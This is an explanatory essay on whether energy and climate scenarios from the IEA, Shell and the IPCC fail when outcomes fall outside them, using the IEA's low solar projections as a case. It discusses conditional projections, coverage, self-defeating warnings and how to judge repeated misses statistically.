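# Do scenarios fail when the future falls outside them? The dispute over scenarios that are not meant as predictions

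## What scenarios are and why a miss is disputed

A scenario describes one way the future could go, given stated assumptions. Energy agencies, oil companies and climate researchers publish scenarios in small sets, usually without saying how likely each one is. Governments and firms use them to think about decisions whose results lie decades away. What actually happens often differs from the scenarios, and people disagree about whether this counts as a failure.

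Solar power is a well-known case. In 2012 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises governments on energy, published a scenario in which the world's solar capacity grew from 67 gigawatts (GW) in 2011 to just over 600 GW in 2035, as the trade outlet pv magazine reported. The world added more than 600 GW in 2025 alone. That brought the total to about 2,800 GW, according to the IEA data in PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. Capacity in 2025 was therefore already more than four times the scenario's figure for 2035.

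One reaction to a miss is to say that the scenario was wrong. *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by Greenpeace's journalism site Unearthed, makes this complaint about a series of IEA reports. The reports from 2002 to 2010 showed the world adding 1 to 5 GW of solar in 2015, but it added 50 GW. The article calls them "massively, breathtakingly wrong every time". The IEA's own reaction, which the article also reports, is that these numbers were never predictions or forecasts, only assessments of where existing policy would lead.

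Two facts make it harder to blame the IEA's low solar projections on simple incompetence. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer compared the agency's yearly reports from 1993 to 2022 with what happened, and wrote in pv magazine that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate while those for solar were far too low. Greenpeace's solar projections also fell short of real growth, according to a guest post on Carbon Brief, a climate news site.

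The critics and the IEA are also not quite contradicting each other. Unearthed compared a number with an outcome, and the IEA responded by saying what kind of statement the number was part of. Whether that response is adequate depends on distinctions that people tend to blur in everyday speech.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or of how likely an outcome is, taking all uncertainties into account. A projection is the number a model calculates for an outcome under a scenario's assumptions. The two are easy to confuse because their numbers can be identical.

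Suppose a town has 1,000 electric cars, and its council pays a grant to anyone who buys one. A consultant tells the council that the town will have 5,000 electric cars in 2035. This is a forecast, so the consultant had to weigh everything that might matter, including the chance that a later council scraps or doubles the grant. If the consultant instead writes that the model gives 5,000 electric cars in 2035 if the grant stays as it is, this is a projection, and the consultant makes no claim about whether the grant will stay.

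In 2035 the town has 9,000 electric cars. The forecast was wrong, but the projection is harder to grade because it was conditional on the grant staying the same. If the council doubled the grant in 2029, that condition failed, and the 9,000 cars are little evidence of what would have happened under the old grant. If the grant never changed, the consultant can't use that defence, because the condition held and the model still gave little more than half the right number.

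Real scenarios depend on many such conditions at once. The IEA's 2012 solar figure came from its New Policies Scenario, which assumed that governments would keep their existing policies and carry out recent commitments cautiously. According to the renewables chapter of that year's report (IEA, 2012), subsidies for renewable energy were $88 billion in 2011 and would have to rise to almost $240 billion in 2035 for the projected trends to come about. To grade the solar figure fairly, one also has to check what happened to the policies and subsidies.

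The consultant's scenario is exploratory, meaning that it starts from assumptions and describes where they lead. A normative scenario starts from a goal and describes how to reach it. If the council wants 12,000 electric cars by 2035, the consultant can work backwards to the grant and charging points needed. If the town ends up with 9,000, it has missed its goal, but that is hardly the consultant's error. The council could still complain if the route turned out to be impossible or far more expensive than the consultant had said.

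*Energy scenario choices*, by Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues, reviews twelve British energy scenario exercises from 1978 to 2002 and sorts them with an older scheme based on the question each type addresses. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative ones what can happen, and normative ones how to reach a specific target. Many of the exercises mixed types. The predictive type includes both forecasts and what-if studies, so even specialists do not all draw the line between scenario and forecast in the same place.

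Developers usually publish several scenarios together as a scenario set, and readers tend to see its lowest and highest values as a range. Suppose the consultant adds a second exploratory scenario, with a doubled grant, which gives 8,000 cars, so that the set runs from 5,000 to 8,000. Coverage means whether, or how often, the real outcome falls inside such a range. An outcome of 7,000 would count as covered even though neither scenario came true, and 9,000 would not. But if the range also includes the normative scenario, with its 12,000 cars, 9,000 is covered. This matters in practice because the IEA and the oil company Shell both publish exploratory and normative scenarios side by side.

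"Miss" can therefore mean an outcome that differs materially from one scenario or an outcome outside the whole set. The complaint about the whole set is more serious, and Trutnevyte and colleagues chose it as their test. They asked whether the British scenarios, taken together, had captured the scale of the uncertainty and included what actually happened, rather than how accurate each scenario had been.

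Coverage would be a statistical test if scenarios had probabilities attached, but most scenario sets lack them. Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019) give one reason in *The Scenario Culture*, an overview of how climate, energy and insurance analysts use scenarios. A handful of scenarios seldom covers everything that could happen, and probabilities over an incomplete list are ill-defined. Developers usually claim that a scenario is plausible, meaning that it could happen, which is a weaker claim than saying it is likely. But when all the supposedly plausible futures in a set are far below the real one, it is still reasonable to ask how the developers judged what was plausible.

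### Where scenarios came from

Pielke's *Hits and Misses* traces the term "scenario" to a group that worked in the 1960s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked largely for the military. It quotes the strategist Herman Kahn, who recalled in 1979 that they had deliberately chosen the word "to deglamorize the concept". Kahn used it to mean a more or less imaginative sequence of events in which each event gives the others a context. He added that some scenarios would reflect the real world and others would not.

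RAND also used scenarios in games. Wheatcroft and colleagues describe a 1973 report by Peter deLeon of RAND on political and military exercises in which two teams faced each other while a game manager set the scenarios. The aim was to put people in unpredictable situations and let them practise making decisions, so it would have been odd to judge a game by whether its scenario came true.

Shell's planners, the best known of whom is Pierre Wack, brought the method into business in the 1970s. Much of its reputation comes from scenarios they showed Shell's managers before the 1973 oil crisis, when the producing countries held back supply and the price jumped. This history is slightly awkward for a method whose users say it does not predict, because people mainly remember that one of the scenarios came true.

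Energy ministries and research institutes also moved from forecasts to scenarios, a broad shift that Trutnevyte and colleagues date to the 1980s. Britain was an early example. In 1978 the UK government published a single energy forecast, which extrapolated 2% economic growth and rising energy prices, and described it as covering "a wide range of possible futures". Critics objected to its high energy demand, and a research institute and Friends of the Earth responded with low-energy futures of their own. In 1979 the Department of Energy published a document that presented two cases, one with 2% growth and one with 3%, and stated that they were not predictions.

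RAND scenarios were mostly stories, but modern energy scenarios also include large tables of numbers for each fuel and year, which anyone can compare with what happened.

### Three developers

The IEA first published the *World Energy Outlook* in 1977 and has published it annually since 1998, according to an archived copy of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* page. It is written mainly for governments, but others read it too. Evans (2026), writing for Carbon Brief, counts it among the most influential annual accounts of where the energy system is heading.

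The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) documentation sets out the two exploratory scenarios in the 2026 edition. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies firmly in place by August 2026. The Stated Policies Scenario adds concrete proposals and official strategy documents, and it lets new technologies spread faster. The edition also has normative scenarios, including one that reaches net-zero emissions in 2050. All the scenarios use the same starting data and the same paths for population and economic growth, and the IEA asks readers not to regard any of them as a forecast.

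An example from the IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) shows how different assumptions about the same law lead to different numbers. Japan's efficiency standard requires new cars to use about 4 litres of fuel per 100 km by 2030. In the Current Policies Scenario, the standard stays at that level after 2030, while in the Stated Policies Scenario, Japan keeps tightening it, to about 3 litres in 2050.

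Shell publishes scenarios at irregular intervals, primarily for its own managers but also for other readers. According to Shell, its latest set, the *2026 Energy Security Scenarios*, has two exploratory scenarios, Surge and Archipelagos, and a normative one, Horizon, in which society pursues efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C. The company says its leadership has used scenarios in making decisions for more than 50 years, but it warns investors not to rely on them.

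The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, is associated with several families of emissions scenarios. Wheatcroft and colleagues list the six IS92 scenarios of 1992, the set from the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* in 2000, and the Representative Concentration Pathways, which replaced that set in 2014. Research groups outside the IPCC built these pathways and, later, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. Climate modellers are the first to use the scenarios, feeding the emissions or concentrations into their models to see how much warming follows. The results reach governments through the IPCC's reports.

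Pielke points out that the IEA updates its scenarios every year and the IPCC only about once a decade, so a poor assumption in a climate scenario can stay in use much longer. Modellers often calibrate the IPCC scenarios to the IEA's, as the Carbon Brief guest post notes, so a low IEA figure for solar can carry over into climate research.

### What authors claim and what readers do

The argument over solar mixes two questions that need separate answers. The first is what people claim when they publish a scenario. The documents and the logic of statements that begin with "if" both bear on that. The second is what readers do with the scenario, which only evidence about readers can settle.

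There are signs that readers drop the "if". In its report on the 2012 *Outlook*, pv magazine called the New Policies Scenario "the course of events realistically envisioned by the report". In explaining why the figures from mainstream models had been too low, the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, later wrote that the IEA in 2012 had "expected" 550 terawatt-hours of solar generation in 2030, a level the world passed by 2018. RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* says that when the 2025 *Outlook* appeared, many people wanted to know which scenario was the most likely future. These readings don't make the IEA's conditional statements false, but a disclaimer can be accurate whether or not anyone heeds it.

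The scenario authors' position is also less clear-cut than their disclaimer suggests. In *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* (2019), the IEA considered how far "we reasonably expect such exponential growth to continue" and gave reasons for doubt. It calculated that, at the recent pace, the world would be adding more than 2,100 GW a year by 2030, well above any previous level of construction. This seems to be a judgement about what will probably happen, and such judgements probably influence the model. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey found the conditional reasoning itself puzzling and asked why keeping the same policies would halt growth if those policies had driven it over the past decade.

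The IEA does publish forecasts, in a separate report. *Renewables 2026* (IEA, 2026) forecasts 3,600 GW of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031, as reported by Touriño Jacobo (2026) in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*. If actual additions differ greatly from this figure, the IEA cannot say that it was only exploring a possibility.

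## What the IEA, Shell and the IPCC authors say their scenarios are for

The IEA forecasts renewable capacity every year, so it could presumably forecast the rest of the energy system too. It therefore needs a reason for insisting that the *Outlook* is not a forecast. Shell and the researchers who wrote the IPCC's emissions scenarios also insist that their scenarios are not forecasts, but the three have different reasons, and a critic who answers one may not have answered the others.

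### The IEA: comparing policies

In its commentary on the 2025 scenarios, the IEA writes that none of them is a forecast, and that having several lets it examine how different policy choices affect energy security, affordability and sustainability. All the scenarios share the same starting data, population and economic growth, so a difference between two of them should come from whatever the IEA chose to vary. A minister who wants to know how much oil a fuel-economy rule would save needs to compare a run with the rule to one without it, and the comparison is useful even though at most one of the runs can come true.

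How easy the comparison is to interpret depends on how the scenarios differ. Japan's fuel-economy standard is a difficult case. The Current Policies Scenario freezes it after 2030, while the Stated Policies Scenario keeps tightening it. Both assume that Japan meets its 2030 target, but the target then runs out, so the IEA has to assume a standard for the next twenty years. Tim Gould, the agency's chief energy economist, told Columbia University's podcast Columbia Energy Exchange that the Stated Policies Scenario assumes a follow-up of similar intensity. This is consistent with the figures, in which the fuel use of new cars starts at 5 litres per 100 km in 2016 and falls by about 1.6% a year until 2030, then by about 1.4% a year until 2050. But neither path after 2030 is existing Japanese policy. A freeze is also an assumption about what future governments will do, and it may be the less natural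 one if a country usually renews its standards.

The two scenarios also differ in ways that have little to do with legislation. In the Current Policies Scenario, poor infrastructure, the cost of connecting new plants to the grid, weak institutions and a lack of finance slow the spread of new technologies. The IEA acknowledges that the scenario therefore tends to show slower adoption than in recent years, and warns against reading it as "business as usual". In the 2025 edition, yearly solar additions in the power sector stall at around 540 GW until 2035.

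Electric cars have a similar effect on oil. Demand grows to 113 million barrels a day in 2050 in the Current Policies Scenario, while in the Stated Policies Scenario it levels off at about 102 million around 2030 and then slowly declines. Gould said the main reason is road transport. In the Current Policies Scenario, countries outside China and Europe have too few public chargers, so electric cars there sell mostly to better-off people who can charge at home. He said the IEA takes a "slightly more downbeat view" in this scenario of how well governments handle problems such as grid integration. Because the two scenarios differ in their assumptions about technology as well as policy, attributing the whole gap in oil demand to policy overstates its effect.

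The Stated Policies Scenario also involves some judgement about likelihood. The IEA doesn't assume that governments will do everything they announce, and it assesses each plan against market, infrastructure and financial constraints. It publishes no probabilities, but it can hardly assess plans this way without some idea of which will probably succeed.

### How the IEA's set changed

The present pair of exploratory scenarios dates from 2010, when the IEA renamed its Reference Scenario the Current Policies Scenario and added the New Policies Scenario, which it treated as central. The 2012 solar figure comes from the New Policies Scenario. In 2019 the agency renamed that scenario the Stated Policies Scenario and said it wanted to reflect governments' plans, not guess how they would change.

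A year later the IEA dropped the Current Policies Scenario, later explaining that energy markets were in turmoil during the pandemic and policies were changing quickly. It restored the scenario in 2025, saying that the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed had passed. At the launch, Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, gave a somewhat different reason, that governments' policies now diverged substantially and policymakers needed a framework (New Energy World, 2025). The same edition left out the Announced Pledges Scenario, in which governments meet all their climate targets on time, because many countries had not yet submitted new targets. The set therefore had a slow scenario in place of a fast one, which Evans called a major shift in emphasis.

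Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, said that Donald Trump had pressured the IEA into resurrecting "a zombie scenario from the past", according to Energi Media's *IEA Puts ‘Poison on the Menu’ But Maintains Net-Zero Scenario*. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, had certainly put pressure on the agency in July 2025, when he said the United States would either reform it or leave it. It is hard to tell from outside whether this pressure decided the matter, and the IEA may also have acted for its own reasons. Even if a government wanted a scenario for political purposes, it can still be useful to compare with others. Hare's more substantive objection, that the assumptions are unrealistic given how fast renewables are growing, would apply whoever had asked for the scenario.

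The revived scenario also differs from the old one of the same name. Its carbon dioxide emissions from energy stay near 38 billion tonnes a year until 2050. Gould said the 2050 figure was 10 billion tonnes lower than when the IEA last modelled the scenario, in 2019. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI, 2025) points to a large downward revision of oil demand as well. "Current policies" now includes six more years of new laws and cheaper technology, so it is awkward to quote the scenario without its year.

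The November 2026 edition appeared during a crisis over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history. But Evans reports that the main scenarios changed little from the year before. This may be partly because the scenarios include a government's response to a crisis only once it is reasonably firm. World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026) describes two "cases" that the IEA added alongside the main set to deal with this. The Additional Response Case includes measures that governments are considering but have not formally proposed. The IEA uses the Low Hormuz Case to examine whether the world could manage without transit through the strait.

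### Shell: preparing managers for surprises

In its standard notice to readers, Shell says its scenarios are meant to stretch managers into considering even events that are only remotely possible. It concludes that the scenarios are "therefore" not predictions of likely events and, as a legal warning, that investors should not rely on them when deciding whether to buy or sell its shares.

Shell would need to warn investors even if its scenarios were forecasts, although the "therefore" makes the warning look like a consequence of the method. American securities law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forward-looking statements if they label them as such and add meaningful cautions. Shell adds similar cautions to its statements about future production and spending, which it does mean as expectations. In the same notices, it says its operating plans reflect what it can reasonably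 expect over the coming years. So the warning is poor evidence about whether the scenarios are predictive.

Pierre Wack set out the planning reason for using scenarios rather than forecasts in two *Harvard Business Review* articles in 1985, after he had left Shell. He thought forecasts were dangerous because they were usually about right. They work while the world stays much as it was, so managers learn to trust them, and they then fail when conditions shift and a warning would be most useful. Scenarios were supposed to change how managers saw the world, so that they noticed such a shift earlier and had already thought about what to do.

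The IEA needs its assumptions to be tidy enough for comparison, whereas Shell can use an improbable and rather untidy scenario as long as it gets managers to think about something they would otherwise have dismissed. Such a scenario may fully serve its purpose even if it never comes true. But Shell would be embarrassed if something happened that its managers should have thought about and none of its scenarios had covered.

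Wack did make some predictions, though. He wanted planners to separate what was truly uncertain from what he called predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to arrive. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which makes it almost certain that towns downstream will flood within days. He applied the same thinking to oil before 1973. His team worked out what it would take for supply to stay cheap and steady, as Shell's managers expected, and found that several very unlikely things would have to happen at once. He compared these to miracles. In effect, he was telling managers that the future they preferred was improbable. Much of the force of Shell's most famous scenarios therefore came from a judgement about likelihood, which the modern notice plays down.

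### The IPCC authors: refusing probabilities

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) contains 40 scenarios by six modelling teams, grouped around four stories about how population, trade, technology and incomes might develop. None includes new climate policies. The writing team, led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, declared all 40 equally valid, assigned them no probabilities and said none was a central or best-guess case.

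The IEA leaves open whether anyone could sensibly say which of its scenarios is likelier. Gould says that the agency is "delegating that choice to the reader", who can compare the assumptions with the world they expect. Members of the IPCC team went further and came close to saying that nobody should make that choice.

In 2001, the IPCC ran the scenarios through climate models and reported that the world would warm by between 1.4 and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100. The range combined uncertainty about emissions with uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to them, and the IPCC didn't say which parts of it were likelier. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected that May in *What is "dangerous" climate change?*, a commentary in *Nature*. Governments had agreed in the 1992 climate convention to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Schneider argued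 that to judge the danger, they need to know how probable an outcome is as well as how bad it would be. He also expected that if the experts didn't provide probabilities, readers would make up their own, with less knowledge of what had gone into the scenarios.

The most obvious way to assign probabilities is to treat everything as equally likely, but this can mean different things. Suppose there are three emissions paths and three climate models, of low, medium and high sensitivity. If all nine combinations are equally likely, the hottest result has a probability of one in nine, because it needs both the highest emissions and the most sensitive model, while middling results can come about in several ways. Another reader might treat every temperature in the range as equally likely, which gives the extremes more weight. With the IPCC's numbers, that reader would put the chance of more than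 5°C at 18%. If the likelihood instead peaks in the middle of the range and falls in a straight line to zero at both ends, the chance is about 7%. Both figures are compatible with the published range, and a government might well act differently on them.

Arnulf Grübler, also of IIASA, and Nakicenovic replied in *Nature* in July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, but the twenty-first century happens only once. They said population, income and technology also depend on one another, so it would be wrong to give each its own probability and combine them as if they were independent. They also worried that probabilities based on expert opinion would hide how little anyone knows. They thought researchers should study the whole range of outcomes rather than guess which was most likely.

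The first argument doesn't really answer Schneider's, because he was asking for subjective probabilities, which express how strongly an informed person believes something. People give such probabilities for elections, which also happen only once. The dependence between population, income and technology makes probabilities harder to assign, but statisticians have ways of handling variables that move together. The worry about false precision seems to me the strongest of the three reasons, because experts have no track record of giving probabilities for emissions a century ahead, so we can't check how good they are at it.

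Schneider was proved right about readers that same month, when Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published *Interpretation of high projections for global-mean warming* in *Science*. They treated the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C. The writing team had perhaps encouraged this by calling the scenarios "equally valid", which can easily be read as "equally probable".

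In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (2004), Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme discussed a better argument for refusing probabilities. Future emissions depend on what people decide, and people may decide differently once they have read the forecast. If the IPCC tells governments that they will probably fail to cut emissions, it is estimating the behaviour of its own readers, who might take the estimate as a warning or as an excuse. But this applies mainly to readers who can influence global emissions. For a town choosing the height of a sea wall, other countries' emissions are a risk it can't control. Barrie Pittock, Roger Jones and Chris Mitchell made a similar point in *Nature* in 2001, warning that without probabilities engineers and planners would have to delay decisions or gamble.

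Later scenario authors also declined to predict the future, and they did not claim that it would fall within the range of their scenarios. When Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues introduced the Representative Concentration Pathways in 2011, they wrote that these were neither forecasts nor absolute bounds. The IPCC partly departed from this position in its 2021 report, which describes the likelihood of the highest-emission scenarios as low. That judgement is part of the long dispute over the pathway RCP8.5.

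### Where the documents sound like forecasts

The title *World Energy Outlook* suggests a view of what is coming, and the IEA's advertising adds to that impression. The IEA's press release *As risks multiply in a world thirsty for energy* (2025) calls the report the most authoritative global source of energy analysis and projections, then says in the next sentence that none of the scenarios are forecasts. The event page for the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) repeats the claim to authority. The claim doesn't strictly contradict the disclaimer, because a projection is conditional and the IEA can be an authority on what follows from a set of assumptions. But if the assumptions hold and the numbers are still badly wrong, the IEA can't say it never claimed to be good at working out what follows from them.

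Birol's foreword to the 2025 edition is harder to reconcile with the disclaimer. He writes that "we are currently heading towards outcomes in the range of 2.5-3 °C". This range roughly matches the results of the two exploratory scenarios, which show warming of about 2.5°C under stated policies and close to 3°C under current ones. On the podcast, the host, Jason Bordoff, put the same claim to Gould but added "absent significant policy technology, or other shifts", and Gould agreed. With that condition, the sentence is a projection of where the world is heading rather than a prediction that it will get there, and Birol plainly wants it to change course.

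So the foreword is consistent with the disclaimer only if one adds a condition that Birol left out. Even then, some judgement about likelihood remains. The range excludes the net-zero scenario, presumably because the IEA doesn't think the world is on that path. Gould was more guarded when Bordoff asked which of the two exploratory scenarios looked closer to reality. He said he would give "a very safe answer" and talked about the benefits of having several scenarios.

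The IEA was more careful with the equivalent figure in 2026. According to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026), the agency attributed warming of 2.5 to 2.9°C to trajectories based on current or stated policies, so it gave the condition along with the figure. Birol also said at the launch that he saw no credible way for the energy world to return to how it was before the crisis. That is a prediction, but he did not present it as the result of a scenario.

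The IEA's table of contents for the 2025 edition lists a chapter section called "Which way is the energy world heading?" Like the foreword, this heading may not imply a prediction, and another nearby refers to how markets play out "in the different scenarios". The IEA's executive summary, *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, comes closer to prediction. It repeats that no scenario is a forecast, then asks what the scenarios "allow us to assert with confidence about the future". It answers with features common to all of them, including rising demand for energy services, a growing role for renewables and a comeback for nuclear power. For instance, it states without any condition or reference to a scenario that global nuclear capacity "is set to increase by at least one-third to 2035".

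Read literally, the disclaimer applies to each scenario separately, so the IEA can consistently deny that any one of them is a forecast and still make a forecast from what they share. But that forecast is justified only if the set covers everything that could reasonably happen. Scenarios from one model, with the same economic growth and population, may agree because the IEA built the same assumptions into all of them. For example, a long global depression could hold back demand for energy services, and no scenario in the set would show it.

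The IEA has come close to claiming that its scenarios cover the range of possible futures. Before publishing the *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), it announced on the report's page that the scenarios would "reflect the wide spectrum of possible outcomes" implied by today's markets and policies. That qualification excludes futures in which markets or policies change drastically, and the remaining spectrum can still be very narrow.

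Nuclear power is a good example. In the 2026 figures that World Nuclear News reports, capacity rises from 420 GW in 2024 to 583 GW in 2035 under current policies and 592 GW under stated policies. The difference of 9 GW is about nine large reactors worldwide over a decade. The gap between these two exploratory scenarios grows to 61 GW by 2050, but the current-policies figure for that year rose by 97 GW, from 728 to 825, in a single annual revision. The net-zero scenario extends the range upwards, to 1,203 GW in 2050, but none of the three main scenarios describes a future in which reactor construction disappoints and capacity stays near today's level.

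## What a miss can and cannot refute

Suppose the world has 450 GW of nuclear capacity in 2035, far below the 583 and 592 GW in the IEA's two exploratory scenarios of 2026. Critics would call the scenarios wrong, and the IEA would presumably reply that it never made a forecast. To judge between them, we need to know which claim the 450 GW is evidence against, because a set of scenarios can involve at least five claims.

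| Claim | What would count against it | Is one miss enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: if these conditions hold, this follows | The conditions hold and the outcome is very different | Only if the conditions held |
| Possibility: this future could happen | Proof that it conflicts with known facts or limits | No |
| Coverage: the set spans the futures that matter | Outcomes outside the set more often than the developer allowed for | Only if the developer allowed for none |
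| Feasibility: this goal is achievable | A necessary step turns out to be impossible | Only if people seriously tried |
| Usefulness: thinking with these scenarios improves decisions | People who use them decide no better than people who don't | No |

Developers don't all make all five. Shell mainly claims usefulness, for instance, and van Vuuren and colleagues declined to claim coverage.

### When the conditions fail

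Events can't logically refute a conditional claim whose condition failed. This is the developers' best defence, and the consultant had the same one when the council doubled its grant. If governments withdrew their support for new reactors in 2028, the 450 GW wouldn't show that the IEA had misjudged where the policies of 2026 would lead.

Legal Planet's *Scenarios*, a post on an environmental law blog, concedes that the projections of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) have a terrible record as predictions. They leave out new policies, new technologies and political upheavals, some of which are sure to happen within 10 or 20 years. But the post defends the projections as a reference point that analysts can use to work out how far each disruption would shift the energy system.

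In elementary logic, an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true whatever comes after the "then". By that rule, the consultant could have projected a million cars and been just as right. But the council wants to know how many cars there would have been under the old grant, and since nobody can observe that, events neither refute the projection nor confirm it. When the conditions fail, a developer who refuses blame for misses should therefore refuse credit for hits as well.

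A scenario's conditions also never hold exactly. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, give the example of an airline that projects its earnings for a 2% and a 5% rise in travel and then sees a rise of 3%. If any deviation excused a miss, no scenario could ever fail, but a small deviation should normally have a small effect. As long as more travel means more earnings, the airline's earnings at 3% should lie between the two projections, and if they don't, either the model or some other assumption was wrong. Similarly, if the council raised its grant by half, the consultant's figures for the old grant and the doubled one imply between 5,000 and 8,000 cars, so a count of 9,000 would need explaining.

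Analysts can sometimes rerun the model with the conditions that actually occurred, which helps separate wrong assumptions from a wrong model. Howerton and Lessler point out that a model that passes this test may still be badly wrong about other conditions. For example, it could be right about the grant the town received but wrong about the one the council had asked about.

### Warnings that prevent what they describe

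Sometimes the conditions fail because people read the scenario. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, discusses a 1963 example from the philosopher Buck. An economist predicts a wheat glut and a sharp fall in the price. Growers believe the forecast and use their land for something else, so the glut never arrives and the price may even rise. Harel separates the failed prediction from the general theory it was deduced from. The theory that a glut lowers prices may still be sound.

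The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends that forecasters state the condition their warnings depend on. They can warn of what will happen if nobody responds, and separately say what will happen given the response they expect.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for the forecast's own effect on the outcome. Suppose wheat costs $100 a tonne and would fall to $60 if growers planted as usual. For every dollar the forecast is below $100, however, growers cut planting enough to raise the price by a dollar. A published forecast of $60 then leads to a price of $100, while a forecast of $80 leads to a price of $80 and so remains correct after growers respond to it. A commenter on the blog post notes that such a forecast always exists if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast and stays within fixed limits.

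But people may react abruptly. If growers ignore any forecast of $90 or more but cut planting drastically in response to a lower one, the price might be $60 after a high forecast and $100 after a low one, so no published number would be right. Harel also concludes that reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases.

This defence is easy to abuse, because a disaster that a warning prevented looks just like one that was never going to happen. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec 2011) treats the matter in terms of probability, which helps show how much credit a warning deserves. Suppose a warning cuts the chance of a disaster from 50% to 30%, and no disaster follows. The warning raised the chance of that outcome from 50% to 70%, so the probability that it made the difference is 20 out of 70, or about 29%, even though the warning was very effective.

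Researchers can check whether a warning could have had such an effect. Van Basshuysen argues in *Performative Power in Science* that a model or prediction's influence depends on how many people it reaches, whether they accept it and how much it matters to them. Researchers can also compare places that reacted differently, as Unintended Consequences' *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)* does for the millennium bug, a fault that people feared would disable computers in 2000. Repairs may explain why little went wrong in countries that invested heavily in them, but not why little went wrong elsewhere.

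The direction of the miss matters too. High-emission scenarios may well have helped bring about the climate policies that made them less likely. That explanation fits the IEA's low solar figures much less well, since anyone who believed them had a reason to invest less in solar power, which would have made the figures more accurate.

### Is anything left to test?

If developers can blame every miss on failed conditions or on their readers' reactions, no outcome can count against their scenarios. Critics conclude that such scenarios tell us nothing about the world. *Never Trust a Projection*, a post on the blog Climateer, makes a related complaint about numbers published without a margin of error. It compares two projections of world energy use in 2050: 326 quadrillion British thermal units from the IEA, which assumes that the world reaches net-zero emissions, and 886 quadrillion from the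 EIA, which assumes business as usual. If the real figure turns out to be 600, both agencies can say that their conditions didn't hold.

The objection is sound against a developer who uses the disclaimer to excuse every miss. But the argument that a scenario's conditions did not hold only protects conditional claims, and even those can be tested when the conditions roughly hold or someone reruns the model. The argument does not protect an unqualified claim that the future will lie within the set of scenarios, because that claim is a prediction even if none of the scenarios is.

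Some developers have made this prediction. In 2014 Gary Dolphin of National Grid, the British network company, said that it attached no probabilities to its scenarios but liked to believe that they "collectively define an envelope within which the true future lies", as Wheatcroft and colleagues report. A single outcome outside the envelope would refute this claim, taken literally. The IEA's more qualified promise of a "wide spectrum" of outcomes would be harder to refute.

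### How many misses are too many?

A sensible developer would expect some outcomes to fall outside the range. Suppose one publishes ranges for ten independent quantities, intending each range to have an 80% chance of containing the real value. If the ranges are as good as intended, two of the ten will miss on average. The probability of exactly *k* misses is C(10, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(10−*k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* quantities out of ten. Adding up the probabilities for six to ten misses gives about 0.6%, so after six or more misses one could reasonably conclude that the ranges were too narrow.

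A single miss would not show that, since at least one miss occurs 89% of the time. Even four or more misses occur about 12% of the time.

The result depends on the 80% coverage figure. If the developer meant the ranges to hold half of all outcomes, six or more misses would occur 38% of the time. If the ranges were meant to hold 95%, the chance would be about three in a million. Without a declared coverage, the same six misses may be strong evidence against the ranges or unremarkable, and no test can settle which. Critics who then say the set has failed because several outcomes fell outside it are assuming a coverage figure that the developer never gave.

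Ranges can also be too wide. If a declared coverage of 80% were accurate, thirty independent quantities would all fall inside their ranges only about 0.1% of the time. A developer who avoided every miss by publishing enormous ranges would therefore also fail a test of whether the declared coverage was accurate.

A developer can declare a coverage without saying which scenario is most likely. Wheatcroft and colleagues mention that developers could give a probability to "something else", a scenario that stands for everything the others leave out. Declaring a coverage of 80% amounts to giving this scenario a probability of 20%. A coverage is still a probability, so it wouldn't satisfy Grübler and Nakicenovic, but it requires much less of the experts than a probability for each emissions path.

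### Misses in successive editions

Ten annual editions of a report are not ten independent tests. Unearthed, for example, judged several IEA reports by a single outcome, the solar capacity added in 2015. If something extraordinary happened to solar in the years before 2015, all the editions missed because of it. The same agency also produces every edition, and it presumably keeps much of its model and many of its assumptions from year to year.

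Dependence between the ranges greatly changes the odds of repeated misses. Ten independent ranges with 80% coverage would all miss about once in ten million times. If the ten always hit or miss together, they all miss 20% of the time. In a milder case, the editions might form two independent batches of five, with the editions in each batch hitting or missing together. Six or more misses would then require both batches to miss, which happens 4% of the time, compared with 0.6% if all ten were independent. Different fuels in the same edition aren't independent either, since more solar power than expected tends to mean less coal.

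A run of misses in one direction is still informative, because the developer can see the earlier ones. The IEA couldn't know in 2010 what would happen in 2015, but it could check whether its previous editions had been too low for 2009. If a forecaster uses this information fully and aims for the middle of what could happen, the next forecast should be about as likely to be too high as too low. The fairest test uses each edition's figure for the following year, so that every edition is checked against a different outcome. Such a forecaster would miss in the same direction ten times in a row only about 0.2% of the time.

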